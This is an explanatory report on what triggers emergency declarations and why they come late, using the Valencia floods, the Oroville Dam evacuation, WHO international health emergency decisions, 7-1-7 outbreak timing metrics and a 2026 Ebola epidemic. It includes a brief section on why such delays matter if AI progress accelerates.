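# Emergency Declarations: What Triggers Them, Why They Come Late, and What This Means for AI

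## What is an emergency declaration, and where is time lost before one?

An emergency declaration is an official statement that an emergency exists. Some declarations give a government legal powers or release money, while others have no legal effect and are meant to draw attention. A declaration is one kind of trigger, a condition or decision that formally moves an institution from routine work to emergency action. Another is a convening, a meeting of the people with the authority to decide on a response. Health agencies, disaster services and financial authorities all depend on triggers, and officials may know of a danger for hours or months before anyone uses one.

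The floods in the Spanish region of Valencia on 29 October 2024 are a recent case. Two days earlier, Spain's weather agency, AEMET, had put the chance of torrential rain at 70 per cent, Euronews (2024) reported. At 7:31 and 7:36 on the morning of the floods, its forecasters phoned the regional civil protection service about a red warning, the highest level, according to the environment ministry's chronology (MITECO, 2024). The University of Valencia had told its staff the day before not to come to work, according to Reuters. But the region's crisis coordination centre, Cecopi, did not meet until around 5 p.m., according to Firstpost, and the mass alert to mobile phones went out at 8:11 p.m. By then the Poyo ravine had burst its banks. Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026) reports 233 deaths.

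DW reported that the regional emergency centre had advised people that morning to avoid driving, and that towns along the Magro river received a warning shortly before midday. But the phone alert came more than twelve and a half hours after the red warning. About nine and a half of those hours passed before Cecopi met, and about three afterwards. The two delays had different causes. Ara's *The head of 112 admits that the Spanish government had already considered* reports testimony that officials were already considering the alert at 6:35 p.m. *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón* (Ballester, 2026) summarises testimony from a senior emergency official, who attributed the delay in sending the alert to a debate over confining people to their homes and to edits of words that sounded too Catalan. An earlier meeting would have dealt with the longer delay, but would not by itself have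 settled the argument that followed.

### The five parts of a trigger

Any trigger has a condition that is supposed to set it off, a person or body that may invoke it, a standard of evidence, something it unlocks, and a way of ending. Written plans often cover some of these and leave the rest undecided until the crisis.

Conditions are clearest where engineers have written them down. Mileti and Sorensen (2015), in *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies*, advise emergency managers to agree on them in advance with the dam's operators. In their example, new seepage near a dam means threat level I, and the public need only follow the news. If the seepage turns cloudy or flows faster, the threat rises to level II and people prepare to leave. A rapidly growing sinkhole means level III, and people evacuate by car. Water running through a breach means level IV, and people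 should escape however they can, on foot or by moving to a higher floor if necessary.

Time can also be lost when people are unsure who may declare an emergency. Sorensen and Mileti studied the February 2017 evacuation below Oroville Dam in California, where erosion was advancing towards the emergency spillway, the overflow that takes water when the reservoir is full. *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation* (2018) reports that the people on top of the dam discussed when to call the situation an emergency and who had the power to do so. A 1970 model law for American dams, quoted in *Avoiding Disaster*, had tried to settle who decides by making the state's dam safety agency responsible for determining that an emergency exists.

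Infobae reports that no court has yet settled criminal responsibility in the Valencia case and that the inquiry will run into 2027. The regional high court refused to investigate Carlos Mazón, then the region's president, and held that his office did not automatically make him criminally responsible for citizens' safety. In October 2026 the investigating judge wrote that there were clear signs some deaths might not have occurred if the regional minister responsible for emergencies and her deputy had carried out their duties. She also pointed to mistakes in their understanding of their own powers.

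The condition for a declaration is separate from the evidence required to show that it has been met. Cholera may be spreading in a district (the condition) while the authorities wait for a laboratory to confirm it (the evidence). *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states* names three outbreaks, in Iraq in 2008 and 2015 and in South Sudan in 2014, in which reliance on laboratory confirmation appears to have held back a full response.

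A trigger can unlock money, legal powers, a meeting or simply attention. Cecopi was a meeting, and the phone alert only needed to draw attention. But the alert's first draft also ordered people to stay indoors, while the version that went out only recommended avoiding travel. If the testimony about the debate is right, officials had tied a warning to a far more disruptive order, and the argument over confinement delayed the warning too.

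The US National Weather Service set its Oroville warning to expire at 4:15 p.m. the next day. In Mileti and Sorensen's guide, threat levels can go down as well as up when the physical signs change. If a plan has neither an expiry time nor a way to lower the threat level, someone has to decide that the emergency is over, and that decision needs its own authority and evidence.

Some triggers depend on judgement. For example, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides, with advice from outside experts, whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the organisation's formal alarm. Others are fixed thresholds. Under a dam's emergency plan, for instance, the threat level rises once the water reaches an agreed height.

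### From onset to action

The path from a danger to a response has six points. Onset is the moment the danger begins, whether or not anyone notices. Detection comes when somebody notices, and notification when the news reaches an authority that could act on it. Then officials convene, they declare an emergency (or issue a warning, or decide against both), and action starts on the ground. In real crises, some steps are skipped or happen out of order. With a good forecast, detection can come before onset, as it did in Valencia, and some residents below Oroville left before any official told them to.

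A lag separates each point from the next, and the lags have different causes, so a response can be late even when the declaration was not. Suppose the same disease breaks out in three towns, and each town starts vaccinating 30 days after its first case.

| Lag in days | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset to detection | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Detection to notification | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Notification to convening | 2 | 2 | 2 |
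| Convening to declaration | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Declaration to action | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| **Total** | **30** | **30** | **30** |
| Day of declaration | 26 | 26 | 10 |

In Town A, clinics treated patients for nearly three weeks without recognising the disease. Town B's officials knew about it within a week but then argued over whether to declare an emergency. Town C declared one on day 10 but had no vaccine in stock. Judged only by declaration date, A and B look equally slow and C looks faster, but people in all three towns waited equally long for help. A rule that forced officials to decide within two days of meeting would save 16 days in Town B and none in the other two.

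Data from real outbreaks also show delays spread across the steps. Bruckner and Checchi (2011), in *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010*, collected reports on 38 outbreaks and dated each step where they could. They counted an outbreak as detected on the day a report went to the highest appropriate authority, so their figure for detection includes notification. The median time from onset to detection was 29 days, with a range from 7 to 80. Counting from detection, the median was 7 days until investigators arrived, 23 until a laboratory or other test confirmed the cause, 30 until the country's health authorities declared an outbreak and 55 until a vaccination campaign began.

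The authorities typically heard about an outbreak roughly a month after onset and took about another month to declare it. The first vaccinations came more than three weeks after that. These figures are uncertain because each median comes from a different handful of outbreaks, and only three outbreaks had usable dates for the whole period from onset to declaration. Bruckner and Checchi also suspect that small outbreaks that health workers caught early rarely appear in journals. Still, the figures give no reason to think that the declaration was the only slow step, or even the slowest.

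Detecting an outbreak can take longer than everything officials do afterwards. In Uganda's 2022 Ebola outbreak, a laboratory confirmed the first case on 20 September, but investigators later traced the first symptoms back to 8 August. *The geography of waiting*, a paper on Ebola surveillance in East Africa, partly attributes the delay to private clinics with weak links to the national surveillance system, where 26 of 43 early patients had first gone. In West Africa, the first known victim of the 2014–2016 epidemic is now thought to have died on 28 December 2013, and the WHO was notified 85 days later, on 23 March 2014. Changing how emergencies are declared could not have shortened that delay, because the people who might have declared one did not know about the outbreak.

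The cholera study links delays to their causes. It found a long delay, of around two weeks, between the first patient's symptoms and the response in 29 of the 67 outbreaks for which it had a response date. Remoteness hid one outbreak in Papua New Guinea from the surveillance system. In six others, including Ethiopia in 2015 and Zimbabwe in 2018, the local response was too weak and had to wait for help from the capital or from outside partners. The study links only one delay, in the Central African Republic in 2011, to securing a government declaration and mobilising outside organisations. The researchers inferred these causes from published reports, and several may have contributed to the same delay.

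The 2017 evacuation at Oroville shows the chain minute by minute. At about 2 p.m. on 12 February, geologists became alarmed and estimated that erosion would reach the base of the emergency spillway in two hours. Photographs reached the incident commander around 3 p.m. Some time later he asked whether the sheriff of Butte County knew, unaware that the sheriff was standing behind him. The managers met at 3:30. The sheriff asked whether anyone could give him a reason not to evacuate, nobody could, and by 3:50 he had decided to do it. The first message reached the public at 4:21, about 140 minutes after the geologists became alarmed. About 90 of those minutes passed before the meeting, and the decision took only 20. By the geologists' first estimate, the erosion should have reached the spillway about 20 minutes before the message went out.

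Two counties further downstream had to make the same decision. For all three counties, Sorensen and Mileti separated the time officials took to decide on a warning from the time they took to send it, using best estimates of both. Earlier research had not separated the two.

| County | Sheriff notified | Decision | First message | Minutes to decide | Minutes to send |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butte | 3:30 p.m. | 3:50 p.m. | 4:21 p.m. | 20 | 31 |
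| Yuba | 4:00 p.m. | 4:45 p.m. | 5:33 p.m. | 45 | 48 |
| Sutter | 5:00 p.m. | 5:50 p.m. | 6:03 p.m. | 50 | 13 |

Butte County probably lost its half hour after the decision because someone had to write the message from scratch. In Yuba County, the system for sending alerts failed. Sutter County spent longest on the decision, then sent its message quickly. Which institution appears slow can depend on when the clock starts. Sutter took 63 minutes from notification to its first message and Yuba took 93, but Sutter's message went out half an hour after Yuba's because its sheriff was notified an hour later. Meanwhile, the Weather Service had sent a phone alert to all three counties at 4:35.

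A message drafted beforehand would have helped Butte, while a backup alert system would have helped Yuba. The only flood map at the command post showed the collapse of the entire dam, so officials had to guess which areas a spillway failure would reach. Bernfeld (2020), in *Obstacles to Timely EM Messaging*, interviewed 15 emergency managers about the same part of the chain and heard of a similar mix of obstacles, from interpreting the threat to organisation and technology. Notification is also weaker wherever one body forecasts and another must warn. The European Environment Agency, in an analysis that Context reported, blamed split responsibilities and limits on data-sharing for the failure of early warning in the 2021 floods in Germany and Belgium.

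### False alarms and missed warnings

A false alarm is a warning or declaration for an event that does not happen. A missed warning is an event for which no warning or declaration came in time. In 1977, two volunteer firemen looked at Kelly Barnes Dam in Georgia shortly after midnight and saw nothing wrong. They warned some residents of possible trouble because of the rain, but nobody issued a dam-failure warning before the dam failed at about 1:30 a.m. Valencia also counts as a missed warning, because most of the victims had already drowned when the alert went out.

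Oroville was a false alarm by this definition, since the spillway held. That is little evidence of whether the sheriff was right to evacuate. He had been told that a wave up to 30 feet high might be about an hour away. The operators were also releasing more water through the damaged main spillway to lower the lake, so nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise. The two terms describe outcomes, and a sound decision can lead to either. An official who demands less evidence before warning will miss fewer events but raise more false alarms.

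### Why the question is asked about AI

A delay matters more when the danger grows faster. If a government needs three months to get from detection to action, it uses up a quarter of its time when a problem takes a year to become unmanageable, and all of it when the problem takes three months. Progress in artificial intelligence could speed up sharply, for instance if AI systems came to do most of the research that produces their successors, and institutional procedures that had been fast enough could then be too slow. The danger might also be harder to detect than a flood, because the earliest signs could be in a company's internal results, which no public authority would see unless the company reported them.

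## How does the WHO declare an international health emergency, and why has it been late?

The WHO's power to declare an international emergency comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind 197 states. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member countries, rewrote the regulations in 2005, after the 2003 outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS showed how outdated they were. The new version took effect in 2007 and introduced the "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC). By the end of 2024, Directors-General had declared eight of these emergencies: H1N1 influenza in 2009, polio and West African Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016, Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2019, COVID-19 in 2020, and mpox in both 2022 and 2024.

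### From first report to declaration

The process normally starts with a government, whose health authorities should assess any report of an urgent event within 48 hours. *Global Public Health Security* sets out four questions for this assessment: whether the event has a serious effect on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it has a real chance of spreading abroad, and whether other countries are likely to respond by restricting travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. For smallpox, SARS, wild polio and new subtypes of human influenza, a single case is enough to require notification.

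The WHO can also receive reports from other sources. It must then ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to reply. If the government turns down an offer of help and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other countries.

The Director-General has to judge whether the event meets the three criteria for a PHEIC. The event must be extraordinary, pose a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. There is no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries. The disease does not have to have crossed a border already, because the second criterion requires only a risk to other states.

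If the Director-General thinks an event is an international health emergency, they consult the affected government. If the two agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency. In practice, Directors-General up to 2024 heard from the committee before declaring an emergency. But in May 2026, the WHO announced an Ebola emergency before the committee had met, according to dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency*.

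The Director-General picks the committee's members for each event from a standing list of experts. At least one should be an expert nominated by the affected state. That state may also present its case, but it cannot ask for a postponement to do so. The COVID-19 committee had 15 members, according to one of them (Jee, 2020, *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*). Only the Director-General can convene the committee and make the final decision, and members have no formal way to raise an alarm about an event they have not been asked about.

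A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers, tracing contacts or vaccinating people at risk. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines them as "non-binding advice". They lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The emergency itself has no fixed expiry date, and the polio emergency declared in 2014 was still in force more than ten years later.

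The written deadlines add up to five days: two for the assessment, one for the notification and two for the consultation. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* records that the first Emergency Committee met by teleconference in April 2009, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it. At that pace, a declaration could follow an urgent report within a week. But the Regulations set no deadline for the Director-General to open the consultation or call the committee, and some of the longest delays have occurred at those points.

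### What a declaration unlocks

Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026) argue in *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* that the strength of a declaration is that it rapidly mobilises international coordination and money, and speeds up work on drugs and tests under emergency authorisation. Jee writes that a declaration is also meant to alarm countries with weak health systems so that they prepare. A declaration also allows the WHO to pass on what the affected government reported in its notification. Without one, the WHO may do so only in certain cases, such as when it has confirmed that the disease has spread internationally.

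A declaration obliges governments to do very little. They decide for themselves whether to follow the WHO's recommendations, and some close their borders against its advice. A government whose measures seriously disrupt international traffic has to inform the WHO within 48 hours and explain its reasons, and the WHO can ask it to reconsider.

The Regulations also don't set up a fund that a declaration would open. Think Global Health reported that poorer countries pushed for one in the negotiations over the 2024 amendments, but the United States and some other wealthy countries resisted. The negotiators settled on a mechanism to coordinate existing sources of finance. The amendments require the WHO to help countries obtain vaccines, medicines and other supplies during an emergency, but other governments have to assist only as far as their laws and resources allow.

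A country facing a declaration can therefore expect attention but not necessarily money, and it risks travel bans that the WHO has no power to lift.

### Where the time went

Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) traced every event that a committee had considered by early 2020 in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency*. The table shows five that ended in a declaration. It leaves out polio, an old disease with no comparable starting date. Each row measures time from a different starting point, so the durations are not strictly comparable, but the numbers of meetings are.

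| Event | Declared | Meetings needed | Time already gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 1 | About 1 month since detection of the first cases |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | 1 | More than 4 months since notification |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 1 | 2 months since a regional alert |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 July 2019 | 4 | More than 11 months since the outbreak began |
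| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 2 | 8 days since the committee first met |

The committee acted quickly once it was asked to consider the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. It met on 6 and 7 August 2014 and found that the outbreak met all three criteria. But the WHO had known about the outbreak since 23 March, 136 days earlier, and by August Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone had all reported cases. Clearer criteria would not have shortened this delay, because nobody had asked a committee to apply them. The epidemic went on to infect about 28,000 people and kill more than 11,000. The committee took even longer to meet about MERS, a respiratory disease caused by a new coronavirus. The WHO learned of the first case in September 2012, and the committee first met in July 2013. It met ten times and never recommended a declaration, even after an outbreak in South Korea in 2015 with 186 confirmed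 cases and 38 deaths.

In the Congolese outbreak, much of the delay came after the committee had started meeting, because it declined three times to recommend a declaration. At the third meeting, on 14 June 2019, it called the outbreak extraordinary and acknowledged that cases in Uganda amounted to international spread, but still found that the event did not meet all three criteria. It changed its mind on 17 July, after doctors confirmed the first case in Goma, a Congolese city of two million people. That case was new evidence of spread within the country, a month after the committee had accepted that the disease had already crossed the border.

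With COVID-19 the delay was a week rather than 11 months. The committee met on 22 January 2020, and the Director-General announced that there was not enough information from China to decide. The next day its members were almost evenly divided, and the committee concluded that it was too early to declare an emergency. A week later it recommended a declaration, citing a significant number of additional cases in other countries. The harm from a week's delay depends on how fast the disease spreads. If cases double every three and a half days, they quadruple in a week.

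The mpox committee of 2022 was divided too. At its first meeting, it advised against a declaration because few patients had needed hospital care, although the disease was spreading in countries that had never had an outbreak. The members failed to reach a consensus at the second meeting, and the Director-General then declared an emergency on his own authority. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, a 2025 analysis of committee statements, describes this as the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee, though "overruled" may be too strong, since the committee had not agreed on its advice. The Director-General had the same authority in June 2019 and on 23 January 2020 and could have declared an emergency without the committees' support, so their hesitation only partly explains those delays.

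### What the committees wrote

Both analyses rely on the official statements that follow each committee meeting. Mullen and colleagues read 66 statements on nine events; a third of the statements were on polio. They recorded which of the three criteria each committee had stated or implied, and noted other considerations such as gaps in knowledge or an approaching mass gathering. They left out press conferences, where the explanations depend on what journalists ask. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* covers 101 statements on ten events, from April 2009 to November 2023. One researcher coded these statements by hand without starting from a fixed list of categories, and the whole team then agreed on the themes.

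The committees applied all three criteria unevenly, including whether an event was "extraordinary". Mullen and colleagues found that committees called H1N1 and Zika extraordinary partly because little was known about the viruses, but that no committee used the word for MERS or, in the two meetings studied, for COVID-19. Both of these viruses were new, and scientists knew little about them.

Committees were just as inconsistent in how they applied the criterion of international spread. The first Zika statement did not mention it, although 25 countries in the Americas had reported cases. The polio committee cited the risk of spread at the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, as a reason to extend the emergency. The MERS committee did not count the same pilgrimage as a risk factor, even though MERS mainly affected the Middle East. In some statements, committees seemed to want proof that a disease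 had already crossed a border, which the Regulations do not require. As Mullen and colleagues point out, waiting for international spread defeats the purpose of rules meant to reduce it.

The need for a coordinated response could count for or against a declaration. It supported a declaration for H1N1, polio and West African Ebola. In a smaller Congolese Ebola outbreak in 2018, the committee called on the whole international community to support the response, but advised against a declaration because the existing effort was "rapid and comprehensive". For yellow fever in 2016, the committee found both a risk to other countries and a need for more international support, but still recommended no declaration.

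Some of the committees' reasons had no basis in the criteria. When the committee finally recommended a declaration for the Congo in 2019, its members also complained that the world was paying too little attention. The COVID-19 committee later gave the need to "maintain global attention" as a reason for continuing that emergency.

According to *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, the statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards. Committees also began to declare conflicts of interest, describe their deliberations and admit to disagreements. The 2022 mpox committee was the first to go through all three criteria one by one, but the statement closing that emergency in May 2023 contained no comparable discussion. The COVID-19 committee did not mention all three criteria until it recommended ending the emergency. Fuller explanations make a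 decision easier to check, but they do not make it faster or more consistent with the previous one.

Neither team had access to what members said in private, so some of the apparent inconsistency may be poor drafting. The first H1N1 statement was only 217 words long and left a lot open to interpretation. Mullen and colleagues report that the committee found all three criteria met, while the later paper reports no explicit mention that the event was extraordinary.

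### Travel bans and the charge of politics

Some critics hold that the committees' decisions are political, and the best evidence comes from the committees themselves. During the Congolese outbreak, members debated at length the "possible unintended consequences" of a declaration. In its June 2019 statement, the committee said that formal recommendations would not improve the response. The Director-General had also expressed concern that a declaration could lead to travel and trade restrictions.

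Mullen and colleagues think these fears are legitimate but that the committee should not consider them. In their view, it should decide from the technical evidence whether an event meets the criteria. They add that its members are poorly equipped to judge political effects, and that no committee had ever included an expert in global health law. They think the WHO should deal separately with governments that impose harmful bans.

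But fear of a travel ban is partly a medical concern, since bans can obstruct the response to the outbreak. The Regulations also allow for this concern more than this argument suggests, because their stated purpose includes avoiding unnecessary interference with travel and trade, and Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider the risk of interference with international traffic. This gives the Director-General a basis for weighing the consequences of a declaration. The committee has less of a basis for doing so, because its task is to advise on whether the event is an emergency. Under the rules, a risk of travel restrictions also counts as a reason for a government to notify the WHO, even though the same risk becomes a reason for the committee to hold back when it meets.

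In 2019 the committee was supposed to say whether the outbreak was an emergency, but part of its answer was about whether declaring one would help. That second question is reasonable, but when the two are mixed, a government that hears "no emergency" cannot tell whether the experts think the danger is small or fear that a declaration would backfire. If they fear it would backfire, the government should be preparing. It would be clearer if the committee ruled on the criteria alone and the Director-General publicly explained any decision to withhold a declaration.

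Inconsistent statements are weaker evidence of political influence, because each event gets a new committee and Mullen and colleagues found no clear guidelines on how to read the criteria. Different groups of experts could disagree about the meaning of "extraordinary" without any political pressure. Political considerations can also speed up a declaration. Craig and colleagues describe the decision as "not purely biomedical" and argue that the memory of the West African epidemic has given institutions strong incentives to act early on Ebola. Concern about travel bans can explain some of the delay in 2019, but it is a less convincing explanation for 2014, when the committee recommended a declaration the first time anyone asked it.

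### A lower alert proposed, a higher one added

In January 2020, the COVID-19 committee complained of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision. The Director-General agreed and called for an intermediate level. When the only alarm available is a disruptive one, officials tend to wait until they are sure. An intermediate alert would let the WHO draw attention to an outbreak and issue advice while the evidence was still incomplete. The COVID-19 committee, which was evenly split on 23 January, might well have agreed on one. The committee on the Congo might well have too, since it was already asking for more money and a stronger response while it refused to recommend a declaration.

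An intermediate alert might not help. Governments might respond with the same travel bans, and a divided committee might settle for it as a compromise and delay the full alarm further. The WHO has also had trouble with graded scales before. In April 2009, it declared H1N1 an international emergency while its separate scale of pandemic phases, since abandoned, was still at phase 3, which did not imply person-to-person spread.

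During the negotiations over the 2024 amendments, member states rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events that fell short of a PHEIC but still warranted WHO advice. They instead added a level above the PHEIC, the "pandemic emergency". The Regulations had not defined a pandemic when COVID-19 appeared, and the new term was meant to provide a stronger alert. *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, 2025) contrasts the amendments with the 2005 revision, whose hallmarks were detection and alert. The 2024 amendments gave more prominence to equity and solidarity than to timing.

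A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely to and within several countries, is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and is causing substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk is enough for each of these three conditions. The event must also require rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, although 11 states, including the United States, had rejected them. Seven of the 11 did so because they first needed parliamentary approval.

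The new pandemic emergency level cannot make the first declaration any earlier, because under the amended Article 12 the Director-General considers that level only after determining that an event is a PHEIC. Under the Regulations, both levels carry the same kind of temporary recommendations and the same duty on the WHO to help with supplies, so the higher level mainly adds a stronger signal.

The pandemic emergency category could still lead to earlier PHEIC declarations indirectly. If people come to see a pandemic emergency as the more serious alert, an ordinary PHEIC may frighten them less, and officials may declare one sooner. The PHEIC would then serve as the intermediate alert that member states turned down. The 2026 Ebola declaration fits this idea, since the WHO stated at the same time that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. But one case is weak evidence, and Ebola is the disease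 for which Craig and colleagues would expect an early declaration anyway.

*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* warns that the new level will instead make the old problems worse unless the WHO clarifies two overlapping criteria. The new condition of wide geographical spread overlaps with the existing criterion of international spread, which committees already interpret inconsistently. The paper suggests reserving "extraordinary" for pandemic emergencies and requiring only an "unusual or unexpected" event for an ordinary PHEIC. That would lower the threshold where the delays occur, but it would probably need another round of amendments.

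Other remedies aim to bring the first alarm forward. *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies*, written after the West African epidemic, proposes making a country's need for outside help a primary condition for a PHEIC, so that a weak health system could justify a declaration before case numbers were high. Another remedy is a deadline for convening the committee. If the Director-General had been required to convene it within two weeks of notification in 2014, it would have met by 6 April, four months earlier than it did. It might not have recommended a declaration then, because the outbreak was still much smaller.

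## Does a faster declaration bring a faster response?

A deadline for convening the Emergency Committee would save lives only if health workers then found and isolated patients sooner. Countries now time each step of their outbreak responses, which gives some idea of whether this happens. In the 2026 Ebola epidemic, the WHO declared an international emergency two days after laboratories confirmed the virus, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) still had more than 11,000 confirmed cases six months later.

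### Timing each step with 7-1-7

The 7-1-7 target gives a country 7 days to detect an outbreak, 1 day to notify the authorities and 7 days to complete the first response actions. Frieden and colleagues proposed it in *The Lancet* in 2021. Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues write in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (2026) that the WHO and Resolve to Save Lives, a nongovernmental health organisation, developed it together.

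*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) defines the dates of emergence, detection and notification. For a disease that does not normally occur in a country, the outbreak emerges on the day the first known patient develops symptoms. For a disease that is always present, the outbreak emerges when new cases exceed the usual rate by an amount fixed in advance. Detection is the day anyone first records the event in any system, and notification is the day a responsible health authority hears of it.

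The last clock stops only when the country has completed whichever of seven actions apply: starting an investigation, assessing the risk, confirming the cause in a laboratory, beginning treatment and infection control in clinics, beginning protective measures in the community, informing the public and setting up a body to coordinate the work. Declaring an emergency is not one of these actions. Officials who wait for a test result before doing anything else are using up their seven days, because laboratory confirmation is itself one of the actions.

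Older assessments scored a country's laboratories, staff and plans without checking how quickly they worked in a real outbreak. Measuring only the total time from first case to response would be little better, because clinics, district offices and ministries are responsible for different steps, and the total wouldn't show which step was slow.

Bochner and colleagues tested the target on 41 health events between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Government officials reconstructed the dates from existing records, then met for a day in each country to check them and agree on what had caused delays.

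| Step | Target in days | Median days (range) | Events that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 | 6 (0–157) | 22 of 41 (54%) |
| Notification | 1 | 0 (0–24) | 29 of 41 (71%) |
| Early response | 7 | 8 (0–72) | 20 of 41 (49%) |
| All three | | | 11 of 41 (27%) |

In 33 of the 41 events, responders took the first action within a day of notification, but fewer than half of the responses were complete within a week. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever met all three targets, but none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles did. The median response to those ten outbreaks took 31 days.

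The officials named 129 bottlenecks. The most common one in detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. In notification, it was that whoever found the outbreak failed to tell the right authority. A lack of money and other resources was the main bottleneck in response, followed by slow laboratory confirmation and shortages of medicines, vaccines or protective equipment. Bochner and colleagues sorted the bottlenecks into 26 categories, none of which was waiting for an official declaration. A category like weak coordination could include such waits, but they were evidently not the officials' most common complaint. Money can help without a declaration. After Nigeria set up a fund for early outbreak investigations, its median response time fell from six days to two.

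Newer studies show similar gaps, though the weakest step varies by country. In Cambodia, 48 per cent of 58 events between January 2023 and July 2025 met all three targets, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection*. Only 62 per cent met the detection target, against 88 per cent for notification and 86 per cent for response. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events in Thailand, where detection also had the most bottlenecks, often because patients sought care late. For Liberia, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* records bottlenecks in early response for 82 per cent of 134 events and in detection for 57 per cent.

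These percentages are poor estimates of how countries perform in general. In the five-country study, governments picked the events and judged their own work, and Bochner and two of his co-authors had also helped write the original proposal. Investigators also date emergence in hindsight, so a country that traces an outbreak back to an earlier patient makes its own detection look slower than if it had stopped looking.

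Bochner and colleagues had not tested whether faster responses led to fewer illnesses or deaths, which is the larger gap in the evidence. They listed this as a question for later research.

### The 2026 Ebola epidemic, day by day

Bundibugyo virus is one of several species that cause Ebola disease. It had caused two known outbreaks before 2026, in Uganda in 2007 and in the DRC in 2012. No vaccine or treatment for it is approved.

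The first known patient, a health worker, developed symptoms on 24 or 25 April (WHO 2026 gives both dates) and died in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province in north-eastern DRC. On 5 May the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in the mining area of Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days. A rapid response team investigated in depth on 13 May.

The provincial laboratory in Bunia tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola test, and all were negative. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Update on Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak* (2026) explains that those results ruled out only the Zaire species, the usual cause of Ebola in the DRC. The national laboratory in Kinshasa ran broader tests and confirmed an Ebola virus in eight samples on 15 May. Genetic sequencing then identified Bundibugyo. The DRC declared an outbreak that day, and so did Uganda, where a traveller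 from the DRC had died the day before.

The Director-General of the WHO declared a PHEIC early on Sunday 17 May. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives that date, although the outbreak notice gives 16 May. He told a WHO briefing on 20 May that he was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee, and that he did so because urgent action was needed. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) sets out the temporary recommendations, which followed on 22 May.

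The table compares these dates with 7-1-7. The Ugandan figures come from Kayiwa and colleagues, who reviewed their country's response at a workshop in July. The Congolese figures are calculated from the WHO's dates.

| Interval in days | Target | DRC | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence to detection | 7 | 11 (24 April to 5 May) | 6 (8 to 14 May) |
| Detection to notification | 1 | 0 (5 May) | 0 (14 May) |
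| Notification to completed early response | 7 | At least 10 (5 May to 15 May or later) | 2 (14 to 16 May) |
| Laboratory confirmation to PHEIC | None | 2 (15 to 17 May) | 2 (15 to 17 May) |

The Congolese response took at least ten days because laboratory confirmation, one of the seven actions, took that long. The split between detection and notification is less certain, because someone in Mongbwalu may well have recorded the deaths before 5 May. Detection would then have been faster and notification slower, but the two steps together took 11 days, against a combined target of eight.

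Even the figure of 11 days is probably far too low, because other people were almost certainly ill before the first known patient. Bhadelia (2026) writes that investigators started from that health worker's case only in retrospect, and that the outbreak had begun well before it. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* describes four clusters of illness resembling haemorrhagic fever that BEACON, an open-access surveillance programme, detected in the region in March and April. One, in North Kivu, next to Ituri, was a suspected Ebola case whose laboratory results remained unresolved. Another was in Kasaï, on the other side of the country, so some of the signals may have been unrelated to this virus.

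The WHO's first notice describes a "four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation, but the dates it gives are 19 days apart. If the virus had been circulating for months, both figures understate the delay in detecting it.

The PHEIC itself came quickly, 12 days after the alert to the WHO, whereas in 2014 the committee first met 136 days after notification. Acting without the committee saved little time, since the committee met two days later and would presumably have recommended a declaration then. Most of the time saved came from the willingness to decide immediately after confirmation.

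### After the declaration

When the PHEIC was declared, the DRC had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, in three health zones. By 17 November, according to the WHO, the country had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, and the virus had reached 68 health zones in eight provinces.

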